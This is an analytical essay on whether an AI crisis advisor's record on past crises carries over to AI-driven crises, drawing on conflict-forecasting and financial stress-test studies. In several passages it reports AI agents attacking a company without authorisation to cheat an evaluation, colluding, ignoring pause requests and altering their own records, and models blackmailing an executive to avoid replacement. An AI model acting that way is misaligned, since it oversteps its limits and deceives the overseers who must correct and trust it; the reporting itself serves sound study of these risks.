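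Whether a crisis involving advanced AI can be reversed depends on whether people still control the computers the AI runs on. In July OpenAI was able to shut its agents down because they ran on computers it owned, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model responsible. Past crises caused many irreversible losses, such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers, so leaders have experience of weighing irreversible steps. But none of them had to deal with a model that had copied itself to other people's computers, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies.

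### When familiar signs mean something different

Before 2026, a government that suffered a skilled attack lasting several days, using software flaws that nobody else knew about, could reasonably infer that an organisation had planned it, because such an attack needed people, money and a purpose. In July 2026 this inference would have been wrong. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation, and OpenAI did not know about the attack.

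Suppose the target had been a defence ministry and investigators had traced the agents to servers in a rival country. An advisor that had learned from past cyberattacks might recommend sanctions or a counterattack to deter further attacks. But punishment deters only someone who chose to attack. The better first step might be to call the rival government and ask it to find the developer and shut the agents down. This is a concept shift because the same visible facts call for a different response.

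A government that orders an attack can now claim that its AI agents acted on their own. Advisors would therefore do as badly by assuming an accident as by assuming intent. They need to look for evidence that distinguishes the two, such as whether the rival shares its logs when asked.

The Cuban missile crisis raised a version of this problem. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy did not order the retaliation his advisors had planned for such an attack. An advisor that recommended the same restraint because it doubted Khrushchev had given the order would show some of the skill that an AI accident would require. An advisor that recommended restraint because it usually works in nuclear crises would get the same score without showing that skill, so the staff would have to read their reasons to tell the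 two apart.

People also find attribution difficult, as RAND's *Infinite Potential* found in seven two-hour games that the American research organisation ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The games were part of its "Day After AGI" series (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers played the president's senior national security officials. In the scenario, China spread propaganda that exploited American anger about AI taking jobs and about its safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

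Players in RAND's seven games struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart quickly enough for the answer to be useful. They also felt that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough, and that state officials could face the campaign first without clear communication with federal agencies. This suggests that experienced people would lose some accuracy in an AI crisis, which bears on whether people or advisors would lose more. But all seven games used the same scenario, some players were students, and RAND did not run a comparison game without AI. Players might have struggled just as much with a Cold War sabotage campaign.

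### Situations that no past crisis contains

In the Cuban missile crisis and the 2008 financial crisis, every party was a person or an organisation made of people, so someone could give it an order, make it an offer or threaten it with a penalty. The agents in July had no chain of command. According to OpenAI's account, they divided up work and took on goals from one another's messages, and some dropped their assigned tasks to build up access for the group. They also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Hugging Face had nobody to negotiate with until it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and OpenAI dealt with the agents by shutting them down.

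As long as a developer can shut the AI agents down, the crisis is mostly about the developer, and leaders know how to put pressure on a company. Past crises offer the least guidance when nobody can shut the agents down.

The shortage of precedents is starting to ease. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and testers can draw new cases from the more than 100 organisations it has notified. These cases would mostly test how well an advisor handles an accident involving a company that wants to cooperate, and would be less useful for testing how it handles a rival state that doesn't.

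### An advisor with something to lose

In the thirty backtests, nothing the advisor recommended could affect the advisor or its maker. The ultimatum is different because one way to end it is to stop training the model, at great cost to the developer. If that developer also supplies the advisor, the prime minister would be asking a company's product whether the company should lose its most valuable project. The advisor may even be an earlier version of the model in the data centre.

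Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that her AI advisor favours its maker whenever the maker's interests are at stake. Good results on past crises cannot reduce this worry. A biased advisor and an unbiased one would do equally well on the Cuban missile crisis, for example, because the maker had no interests there. The chance would still be 20% after any number of such successes.

Leaders have long taken advice from people with conflicts of interest. Henry Paulson, the US treasury secretary who led the rescue of the banks in 2008, had previously run Goldman Sachs. That was public knowledge, so colleagues and critics could allow for it, and the president could ask someone who had never worked for a bank. A bias that an AI model picked up in training has no such public record. The other available advisors may also come from AI companies that would lose from a halt to AI development.

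Researchers have found some signs that models favour AI. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between products, academic papers and films from their descriptions. The models preferred descriptions written by a language model, more strongly than human judges did. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave sixteen models from several developers the role of an office agent with access to company email. When the agent learned that the company planned to replace it, some models tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

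The July attack adds evidence from outside a designed experiment. Agents that should have worked separately helped one another cheat on the test, and some tried to alter the records of what they had done. One reason for caution is that, according to Greenblatt's summary, the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The agents were trying to get past an automatic scorer.

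None of this evidence concerns policy advice or shows a model favouring the company that made it. The staff could test for such favouritism by giving the advisor two versions of the ultimatum that differ only in which company owns the data centre. They would have found a bias if its advice changed, and would have some reassurance if it did not, though less if the advisor could tell which version was real.

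A developer can also affect advice openly, through the rules it sets for its models. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack, the safety rules of leading AI models blocked the work because it involved malicious code. The rules had a sensible purpose, but they stopped the victim from using those models during an attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could download and run on its own computers. A developer may also be in a dispute with the government. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and that the government briefly banned the company.

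### When both sides consult the same model

Rival governments are unlikely to buy their AI advisors from the same supplier, but they may end up with similar ones. Anyone can download an open model such as GLM-5.2, and models from different American companies made strongly correlated errors in Spiro's forecasting test. Government versions may not differ much from commercial ones. A former senior US official said American analysts' internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

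Suppose two governments in a crisis must each choose whether to stand firm or give way, and war follows if both stand firm. If each independently stands firm 30% of the time, war follows in 9% of crises. If both instead follow the same AI model, which gives them the same answer and recommends standing firm 30% of the time, war follows in 30% of crises. Backtesting the model on the Cuban missile crisis would not reveal this, because Khrushchev did not have the model to advise him.

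A shared model could also make war less likely. If it consistently advised the side that made the first threat to give way and the other side to hold firm, and both governments followed that advice, they would never both hold firm, just as drivers at a junction avoid collisions by obeying the same traffic light. Which effect a shared model has depends on how it responds to each side's account of the dispute, which no historical case can show. Simulated crises in which language models play both sides are a more promising source of evidence.

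If a leader's rival has a copy of the AI model that advises her, the rival could use it to study the advice she is likely to get. It could describe its ultimatum to the copy from her point of view and ask what she should do if the deadline were two days instead of four. If the model tended to recommend concessions under short deadlines, the rival would know to set one. Kennedy's opponents could only guess what his advisers were telling him. The leader could protect herself by giving her advisor secret information that changes its answers, but this would work only while the information stayed secret.

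The same trouble can arise within a single government. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises a commentary that warns of "synthetic consensus", in which several agencies reach the same conclusion because they use the same models. The commentary gives the example of 2011, when Barack Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound that American forces later raided. A model that combined their views into one probability would have hidden the disagreement from him.

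### What every crisis has in common

The case for transfer starts with the fact that governments in a crisis have to bargain, whatever the technology. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1, one of them would win a war with probability 0.4, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.3 to that country and 0.5 to its rival, so any deal that gives the first country between 0.3 and 0.5 is better for both.

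Fearon's main explanations for why states fail to reach deals that would avoid war are private information and commitment problems. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and has a reason to exaggerate them. A state that is growing stronger also cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

The ultimatum is a commitment problem. Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and the new model will raise the prime minister's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.9. If the rival attacks now, it has a 0.6 chance of taking both years' benefits, so attacking is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, where the 0.1 subtracted is the loss from fighting. If it waits, the prime minister can give it at most this year's benefit, which is worth 1. It can expect nothing next year, because a war would then be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The rival therefore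 attacks, even if she offers everything she can this year. If the model raised her chance of winning only to 0.7, waiting could be worth up to 1.2 and the two sides could avoid war.

In 1981, for example, Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad because it feared what Iraq could do once the reactor was running. An advisor that handled such cases well would probably see that the prime minister faces the same problem of making a promise the rival can believe. It would still need to estimate whether the rival expects her chance to rise to 0.7 or 0.9, and how she could prove that she had stopped training the model. The right decision depends on these estimates, and past crises don't provide them. Physicists could estimate what a reactor would produce, but nobody can say with similar confidence what an unfinished AI model will be able to do.

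Domestic pressure also recurs. Kennedy faced congressional elections within weeks of the missile crisis, and in 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the first bank rescue bill. Australia's prime minister had to respond to the Medicare breach in a country where 44% of people saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to an August survey cited by The Straits Times. The players in RAND's games concluded that hostile propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. An advisor that understands why frightened voters reject a sound plan could apply that understanding to a crisis involving AI.

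Crises have long involved misperception, but AI can now cause it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN report of 18 September by Lillis and Cohen (2026), describes an incident that spring, during the war with Iran. The American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays the details from CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot secret intelligence and details of the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a formal report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the error. The account rests on four unnamed people familiar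 with the episode who spoke to CNN. Later accounts in other outlets repeat CNN's story, and the military did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

A crisis caused by AI can still be familiar, and most of this one had a precedent. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and an inspection found none. An advisor that had recommended checking the evidence in the Yinhe case would probably have given the right advice in 2026.

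Every crisis is also new in some respect to the people in it. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, observe that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for where those forces led. They expect AI to bring even greater disruption than those shocks. An advisor's record on such cases partly reflects how well it handles surprises. The record may still overstate that ability, because the advisor has read decades of books on nuclear strategy written after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy didn't have those books, so the crisis was much newer to him.

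These recurring patterns cover the governments in an AI crisis, including their fears about one another's future strength, their impatient voters and their mistakes about the evidence, but not agents that act without orders. Many of the agents in July already had the answers they needed, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly assumed the test would reject answers they had got by cheating. A diplomat could not have corrected this misperception by sending a message to the other side's leader. Fearon's theory also assumes that each government reasons for itself, so it doesn't cover an advisor that has its own stake or is also advising the enemy.

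Most of the ultimatum is familiar from past crises, since a known government is making a clear demand because it fears how strong the prime minister's country will become. If the advisor bargained well in past standoffs, she has some reason to trust its advice on what to offer and how to word it. She has much less reason to trust a recommendation to keep the data centre running, because no past crisis tested the advisor on a question where its maker had so much to lose.

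## How well models of conflict have worked outside their own era

The prime minister's staff cannot score an advisor on AI crises, because there have been almost none. They can look instead at how well older methods of prediction worked when the world changed, as it did with the arrival of nuclear weapons in 1945, the end of the Cold War and the Arab uprisings of 2011. Political scientists have tested whether models that worked on one side of such a change also worked on the other, and economists have done the same with models that warn of financial crises.

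In a test called an era split, researchers fit a model to one period, which means adjusting its numbers until it reproduces what happened in that period. They then score it on a different period.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of conflict forecasts because conflict is rare. GPT-4o was right in 96% of 120 cases without ever predicting an escalation. Researchers therefore often use the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen country heading for a crisis as riskier than a randomly chosen country that will stay calm. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

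When a model gives only a yes-or-no warning, its AUROC is the average of the share of crises it flagged and the share of calm cases it didn't flag. GPT-4o flagged nothing, so it scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The simple regression that caught all five escalations with about 17 false alarms scores 0.93. AUROC doesn't fall just because crises become rarer, so a lower score in a new era means the model has become worse at distinguishing crises from calm cases.

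### A model that worked until 2004

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict which countries would suffer civil war, genocide or a collapse of their political institutions two years later. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, of which 117 had usable data. They matched each affected country with three stable countries in the same region and compared all four two years before the episode began. Matching by region prevented the model from predicting instability just by identifying less stable regions.

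They tried many possible causes, including income, ethnic diversity and oil exports, and kept four:

- the type of government, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality, compared with the world average that year
- whether four or more neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated heavily against a minority.

The type of government mattered most. The most dangerous type was a partial democracy divided between hostile blocs that refused to compromise, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup. Other things being equal, its odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy.

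Goldstone and colleagues tested the model by simulating the forecasts an analyst could have made each year from 1995 to 2004. For 1995, they estimated the weights of the four variables from data up to 1994 and ranked the world's countries by risk. For each later year, they added the new data, adjusted the weights and ranked the countries again. Of the 21 outbreaks of instability in those ten years, 18 (85.7%) came in countries that the model had placed in the top fifth for risk two years earlier. But of the 251 cases it flagged (one case being one country in one year), 233 stayed calm, so only about one alarm in 14 was followed by an outbreak.

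The imaginary analyst also knew which four variables to use, which nobody knew in 1994. The researchers chose them with data that ran to 2003 and included all but four of the 21 outbreaks, and they re-estimated only the weights from earlier years. The choice of variables therefore drew on most of the outcomes used to test the model. The four outbreaks that came to light later are a fairer test, and the model put three of them in the top fifth, but four cases are very few.

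*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) retested the model on later years and found that it did relatively poorly. It also found that the model's accuracy had varied over the decades and had peaked between 1995 and 2004, the period the original study used for its test. A government that adopted the model in 2005 because of that test would have been judging it by its best decade. Choosing the variables with hindsight probably explains part of the peak, but it can't explain all of it, because the researchers had also seen the decades before 1995, when the model did less well.

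Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings alone did not account for the decline. The uprisings seemed a likely explanation because they broke out in autocracies, and the model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of instability. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. This is a concept shift, meaning that the same facts about a country no longer indicate the same risk.

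Bowlsby and colleagues also retested two models by other researchers, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, and found similar problems. A good score in one period was therefore a poor predictor of the score in the next. They add that a good predictive score is weak evidence that the theory behind a model is correct.

Before the retest, the instability model had looked robust. It was about 75% accurate with information four years old, and it was more accurate in sub-Saharan Africa (about 85%) than worldwide. Its success in many places did not mean it would do well in a later period. The staff's thirty crises also come from many countries, but that variety is weaker evidence than it seems that their success would carry over to a new era.

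### Cold War lessons in earlier decades

In *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992*, Lagazio and Russett divided the period at the end of the Second World War. They trained a small neural network, a program that adjusts numerical weights until its answers match known examples, on pairs of countries between 1946 and 1992. The network used eight facts about each pair in a given year, such as the distance between their capitals, the balance of power, and how much they traded, to predict whether the pair would begin a military dispute the following year. The researchers used only pairs that shared a border or included a major power, which made the task harder because every pair had some real chance of a dispute.

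A neural network trained on Cold War cases got 82.4% of disputes and 72.2% of non-disputes right on Cold War cases it had not seen. On cases from 1885 to 1945, it got 64.8% of disputes and 65.5% of non-disputes right, so the share of disputes it missed doubled from 18% to 35%.

Lagazio and Russett nevertheless conclude that the causes of disputes were stable and that the network did better overall on the earlier decades. They rely on kappa, which measures how much a model's predictions agree with events beyond what chance would produce. The network's kappa was 0.056 for the earlier decades and 0.045 for the Cold War.

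That comparison is misleading because kappa tends to be higher when the event is more common in the test. Disputes were about equally common in the two eras, but the researchers had used most of the Cold War disputes to train the network, so disputes made up only 1.2% of the Cold War test, against 3.6% of the earlier test. If they had made up 1.2% of the earlier test as well, the same accuracy would have given a kappa of about 0.021, less than half the Cold War figure. The network was therefore less accurate on the earlier era than on the Cold War.

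Lagazio and Russett also removed the eight facts one at a time. Without trade, the network identified no disputes in either period, and without the democracy score it identified very few. They take this as further evidence that the same forces were at work in both eras. But they tested one network with one set of weights, so it was bound to depend on much the same facts whichever years they gave it. The better argument for stability is that 65% is well above 50%, so some of what the network learned from the Cold War was also true of the decades before it.

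In *Theme and Variations*, Jenke and Gelpi (2017) tested whether one statistical model of conflict could plausibly cover both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They scored models on cases left out of the fitting. They conclude that the causes of war change substantially between eras, and warn in particular against generalizing findings from the Cold War.

Both pairs of researchers agree that a model should be tested on cases it was not fitted to, and Lagazio and Russett's figures show the kind of loss that Jenke and Gelpi warn about. They disagree about what such a loss means. A network may do worse on the years before 1945 because disputes had different causes then, or because those years are harder to predict in general, for instance because trade records are poorer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a second network on the earlier decades. If it also got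 about 65% right on new cases from those decades, they would be harder to predict. If it got 80% right, the causes must have changed. Lagazio and Russett used the earlier decades only for testing, so their study cannot settle the question.

Similarly, if an advisor did badly in its first few AI crises, the staff would need to know whether other advisors, or the ministers themselves, would have done better.

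The table puts the figures for the two models on the same scale, by treating each model as one that only raises a flag.

| Model and test period | Conflicts flagged | Calm cases left alone | AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability model, 1995–2004 | 85.7% | 81.0% | 0.83 |
| Cold War network, 1946–1992 | 82.4% | 72.2% | 0.77 |
| Cold War network, 1885–1945 | 64.8% | 65.5% | 0.65 |

The network lost 12 points outside its own era. An advisor that was right in 80% of past crises and lost as much would be right in 68% of AI crises, still better than a leader who stayed at 60%. The leader would be more accurate only if the advisor lost more than 20 points. The network did a different task, so its loss only roughly indicates what the staff should expect.

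### Whether war itself changed after 1945

The causes of war could change while wars keep breaking out about as often as before. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested Lewis Fry Richardson's old claim that wars begin at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law. This means that most wars are small, but enormous ones are much more likely than the size of a typical war would suggest.

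Clauset analyzed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, one every 1.91 years on average. Their timing and sizes were consistent with Richardson's claim, even though the period includes the invention of nuclear weapons and a large increase in the number of countries.

The "long peace" that many people believe began in 1945 could be luck. Clauset counted a war as large if at least 26,625 people died in battle. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the drop, he simulated many histories with no underlying change, keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size at random from the historical list. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five large wars or fewer. He estimated that the long peace would have to continue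 for about another 100 years before anyone could confidently tell it from luck.

Clauset concludes that a change after 1945 is possible but cannot have been dramatic. Evidence about rare events builds up slowly. In his data, the rate of large wars fell by half, but it would take about 160 years at the lower rate to be sure that the fall was real. The staff could not learn from thirty crises whether AI had changed how often standoffs end in war.

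The answer also depends on what researchers count. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries makes war seem to decline, because the number of pairs has grown quickly. Clauset objects that this assumes every pair is equally likely to fight. He also acknowledges that a steady worldwide rate could hide changes that cancel out, such as fewer wars among European powers and more in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. A prime minister who knew the worldwide rate could therefore still misjudge the risk to her own country. His data stop in 2003, so they omit Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which has killed far more soldiers than his threshold for a large war.

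### What nuclear weapons changed

Lagazio and Russett's split and Clauset's comparison both fall at about the time nuclear weapons arrived, so both studies bear on how well older knowledge holds up after a new technology appears. Neither can isolate the effect of the bomb, because the same years brought a rivalry between two superpowers and the end of the European empires. Knowing whether two countries shared a border helped the network more with peaceful pairs before 1945 than after. Lagazio and Russett attribute this to the difficulty of using force at a distance with older weapons.

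Writers tried to work out what the atomic bomb had changed before there were any nuclear crises to learn from. In 1946 Bernard Brodie, an American strategist known for his work on naval warfare, published *The Absolute Weapon* with several colleagues. He argued that ten bombs or fewer could destroy any city in the world and that no adequate defence existed. He also argued that having more bombs than an enemy would stop mattering once both sides had enough. If 2,000 bombs could wreck a country's economy, an enemy with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000. The American military's chief purpose had been to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

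Other writers reached similar conclusions at about the same time. In a talk in late 1945, the economist Jacob Viner argued that a surprise attack would gain a country little if its own cities were destroyed a few hours later. William Borden, a former bomber pilot, was less hopeful. In *There Will Be No Time* (1946), he predicted that the next war would open with rocket attacks on the other side's forces, leaving nobody time to mobilise. It would then be unsafe for the United States to build most of its army after the fighting began, as it had in both world wars.

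Some older ideas survived and became more important. Governments had long tried to prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate, as Britain did with its bombers in the 1930s. In Brodie's scheme, retaliation became the main job of the armed forces, so their first task was to ensure they could still strike back after being hit. The old question of whether an ally would keep its promise to fight became more pressing when doing so might lead to the destruction of the ally's own cities. Strategists also returned to the idea that war should serve a limited political purpose. The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 without using its atomic bombs, and much of what its generals knew about supply lines and holding ground still applied.

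Other ideas failed. The rule that the side with more weapons is safer held when neither country could destroy the other, but became unreliable when both could. This was a concept shift, because a lead in weapons no longer meant the same thing for a country's safety. A war that could kill most of the people in both countries within hours was a coverage gap, because it had no precedent.

The old rules also did not fail all at once. In 1948 the British physicist Patrick Blackett argued that atomic bombs would not be enough to win a war against the Soviet Union, because Germany had kept its factories running under very heavy Allied bombing. This argument was reasonable while the United States had only a few dozen atomic bombs, and events in 1948 would not have contradicted it. It became a poor argument after both superpowers had built thousands of nuclear weapons, including far more powerful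 hydrogen bombs. An advisor's past record could similarly remain a good guide through the first small AI crises and then fail after AI systems passed some level of ability that nobody had identified in advance.

Brodie's case is some evidence for transfer, since he saw much of what had changed within a year by reasoning about what the weapon could do. But people remember him because he was right. Many others wrote about the bomb in 1946, and a fair estimate of how well experts reason about new weapons would have to include them all. An advisor that could reason like Brodie would be valuable in an AI crisis, but its record on thirty older crises would not show whether it could.

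### Predicting a crisis and advising in one

The statistical models are a limited guide to how well an AI advisor would do. The instability model used only four variables for each country, so in January 2011 it could not have taken into account that protests were spreading from Tunisia. An AI advisor that read the news would have had that information within hours. It could also recognize that the usual signs of instability no longer applied and explain why.

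However, knowing more does not always help a system outside its own era. Goldstone and colleagues tried neural networks in place of their simple model and found no substantial improvement. When Lagazio and Russett gave their network each dispute twice during training, it learned those examples too closely and correctly classified only 24% of disputes and 28% of non-disputes among new cases from the same era. An advisor has far more capacity to learn the details of its examples than either of these models.

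Another limitation is that the models predict where a conflict will begin, while the prime minister already faces one and is asking how to handle it. A model may become worse at identifying which countries are heading for conflict even if the best way to handle a conflict stays the same.

*What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to her question. It uses move-by-move records, made by people and by a language model, of what each side did in 475 international crises since 1918 to estimate whether each kind of action tended to shorten or prolong the crisis.

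Douglass and colleagues compared the results with two opposing theories. Under the deterrence model, a state should make clear threats and show force so that its rival backs down. Under the spiral model, it should accommodate the rival, because threats frighten the rival into making threats of its own. They found support for neither model in its classic form. They point out that mobilising troops or sending warships can bring calm in one crisis and more trouble in the next, as in the string of crises that led to the First World War.

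This finding could help the case for the advisor. If neither standing firm nor giving way works as a general rule, an advisor that did well in thirty varied crises probably did more than apply one of those rules, and may have responded to the circumstances of each crisis. That skill could carry over to the ultimatum. But the finding also means that the staff cannot assume a move will work again just because it worked before.

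The length of a crisis is also a poor measure of how well a government handled it, because surrender can end a crisis quickly. If the prime minister shut down the data centre on the first day, the crisis might be short, but she could still have made a serious mistake.

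## How well lessons from past financial crises have worked in later ones

In finance, a regulator once did roughly what the prime minister's staff propose by testing two companies against a past crisis. The American government trusted the result until both companies failed, whereas nobody relied on the conflict models while researchers were testing them.

### A stress test built on the 1980s

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders or guarantee them against default. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. Congress had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to regulate them, and told it to base their capital requirements on a stress test. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a firm's losses, and a stress test calculates how much of it the firm would need in an imagined disaster. The two companies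 had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions, plus another 30%.

Congress also required OFHEO to base the disaster on the worst losses on loans from at least two consecutive years, in neighbouring states with at least 5% of the country's population. OFHEO chose loans from 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. The test then assumed that house prices nationwide would follow the path they had taken from 1984 to 1993 in the census region that includes Texas. On that path, prices rose by 2% over the first two and a half years, then fell by 11% from peak to trough. To turn prices into losses, OFHEO used a statistical model of how often borrowers default, fitted to loans from 1979 to 1997.

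The rule took effect in 2002. In a paper that Fannie Mae published, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

The test required little capital. From 2003 to 2007 it required Freddie Mac to hold less than 2% of its assets as capital, while a simpler legal minimum already required between 3% and 4.5%. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied, although Fannie Mae's later corrections to its accounts reduced its 2003 capital to almost exactly the requirement. At the end of March 2008, with house prices already falling, the test showed that both had much more capital than they needed for a ten-year slump. On 6 September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

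### An outdated model and a mild scenario

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, 2015) rebuilt the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. They used a commercial dataset of loans that the two companies held or guaranteed, because OFHEO's data were private.

OFHEO never updated its model of defaults after fitting it. To measure the effect, Frame and colleagues ran the original model with actual house prices and interest rates, so that any error had to come from the model itself. Defaults during the crisis were still four to five times what it predicted. For the end of 2007, it predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5%, but the actual rate was about 2%. Refitting the model every quarter to the latest seven years of data cut the errors after 2006 by about half.

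In data from before 2000, borrowers whose loan covered more than 90% of the home's price were about four times as likely to default as those whose loan covered less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were sixteen times as likely, a case of concept shift.

OFHEO would have struggled to foresee this failure. When Frame and colleagues fitted the model to data from 1994 to 2000, the results closely matched the ones OFHEO had published, although the two datasets shared only six years. A regulator who checked the model against newer data in 2000 would therefore probably have kept it. The model's errors also stayed fairly small from 2002 to 2006.

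The scenario was also too mild. National house prices fell by almost 18%, compared with 11% in the test. They began falling immediately, whereas in the test they rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to go bad.

Frame and colleagues estimated when each version of the test would have shown that the companies needed more capital than the legal minimum for guarantees, 45 cents per $100 of loans.

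| Model of defaults | With OFHEO's house prices | With the house prices of the actual crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never updated | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Refitted, with added facts such as local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

A harsher scenario alone would have brought the warning forward by nine months. Refitting the model alone would also have brought it forward by nine months, or by 15 months with the added facts. Correcting both faults would have given two years' notice. By the time of the takeover, the capital needed under OFHEO's own scenario was 51 cents per $100 of loans in the original model, $1.70 in the refitted model, and about $3.70 in the expanded model.

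The outdated model was the more avoidable fault, since OFHEO could have refitted it with data available at the time. The warning in 2006 depends on a house price path that nobody had yet seen. Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO for assuming that prices would rise first, but not for failing to imagine an 18% fall, because no national fall that large had occurred since house price indices began. They add that a test severe enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it saved.

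The scenario failed because Congress had asked for the worst regional slump on record, and the record contained no national slump.

Even the corrected test would have missed an important risk, because it counted only the loans already on the companies' books. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. As a result, the test implied that if the same slump had come two years earlier, the companies could have survived it with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. In 2002 Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO to leave out future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative.

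The law also made the test hard to change. It required that anyone be able to reproduce the test, so OFHEO published every equation, and a revision would have meant a new round of public rulemaking. The two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007, and Congress controlled OFHEO's budget. A government that had spent years approving one version of an AI advisor might be similarly reluctant to change it.

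### Models that warn of the next crisis

OFHEO only had to judge two companies it already supervised. Early-warning models are used for the harder task of predicting which countries will have a financial crisis, and sometimes when.

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how much models for predicting currency crises would have helped someone in late 1996. Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997, and the crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Berg and Pattillo refitted three models that economists had designed before the crisis, using only data from before it, and compared the predictions with what happened.

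The best of the three models, by Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, tracks 15 monthly indicators, such as exports and foreign currency reserves. Each indicator signals when it crosses a threshold, and the model combines the signals into a probability of crisis within 24 months. Berg and Pattillo counted a probability above 25% as an alarm. Across 23 countries and 20 months, a crisis followed 37% of the alarms, compared with 27% of all months. The model gave an alarm in only a quarter of the months that preceded a crisis. The alarms have an AUROC of about 0.55, which is slightly better than guessing and worse than the Cold War network's AUROC on earlier decades.

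The model did better at ranking countries by how badly the 1997 crisis would hurt them, explaining 28% of the variation. But through 1996 it estimated less than a 17% chance of crisis for Thailand and Indonesia and more than 30% for Brazil, whose currency did not collapse until 1999.

The other two models did no better than guesswork. One, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, had explained 69% of the variation in how hard Mexico's 1994 crisis hit 20 other countries. On the Asian crisis, no version of it explained more than 5%. It had seven adjustable parameters for those 20 countries, so it could fit the Mexican episode closely without capturing a pattern that held in other crises.

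Tornell then published a slightly different version that appeared to predict the Asian crisis well from the Mexican data alone. But he had chosen the changes after seeing what happened in Asia, and other researchers found that the new version did poorly on the crises of 1998. Berg and Pattillo are confident that future papers will also fit crises that have already happened.

People did not clearly do better than the models. Moody's, a credit rating agency, gave no warning about the Asian countries until February 1997, when it lowered its outlook for Thailand. Currency traders' expectations did not help predict crises. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reviewed several models that International Monetary Fund staff had tracked since 1999. One of the models that forecast furthest ahead predicted crises better than guesswork, agency ratings and private analysts'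 risk scores. Two short-range models from private firms generally did poorly.

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, set an easier test. They asked whether facts from 2006 and earlier could explain why the crisis hit some countries harder than others, without trying to predict when it would happen. They measured its severity in 107 countries by combining economic growth, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings, and tried more than sixty possible causes.

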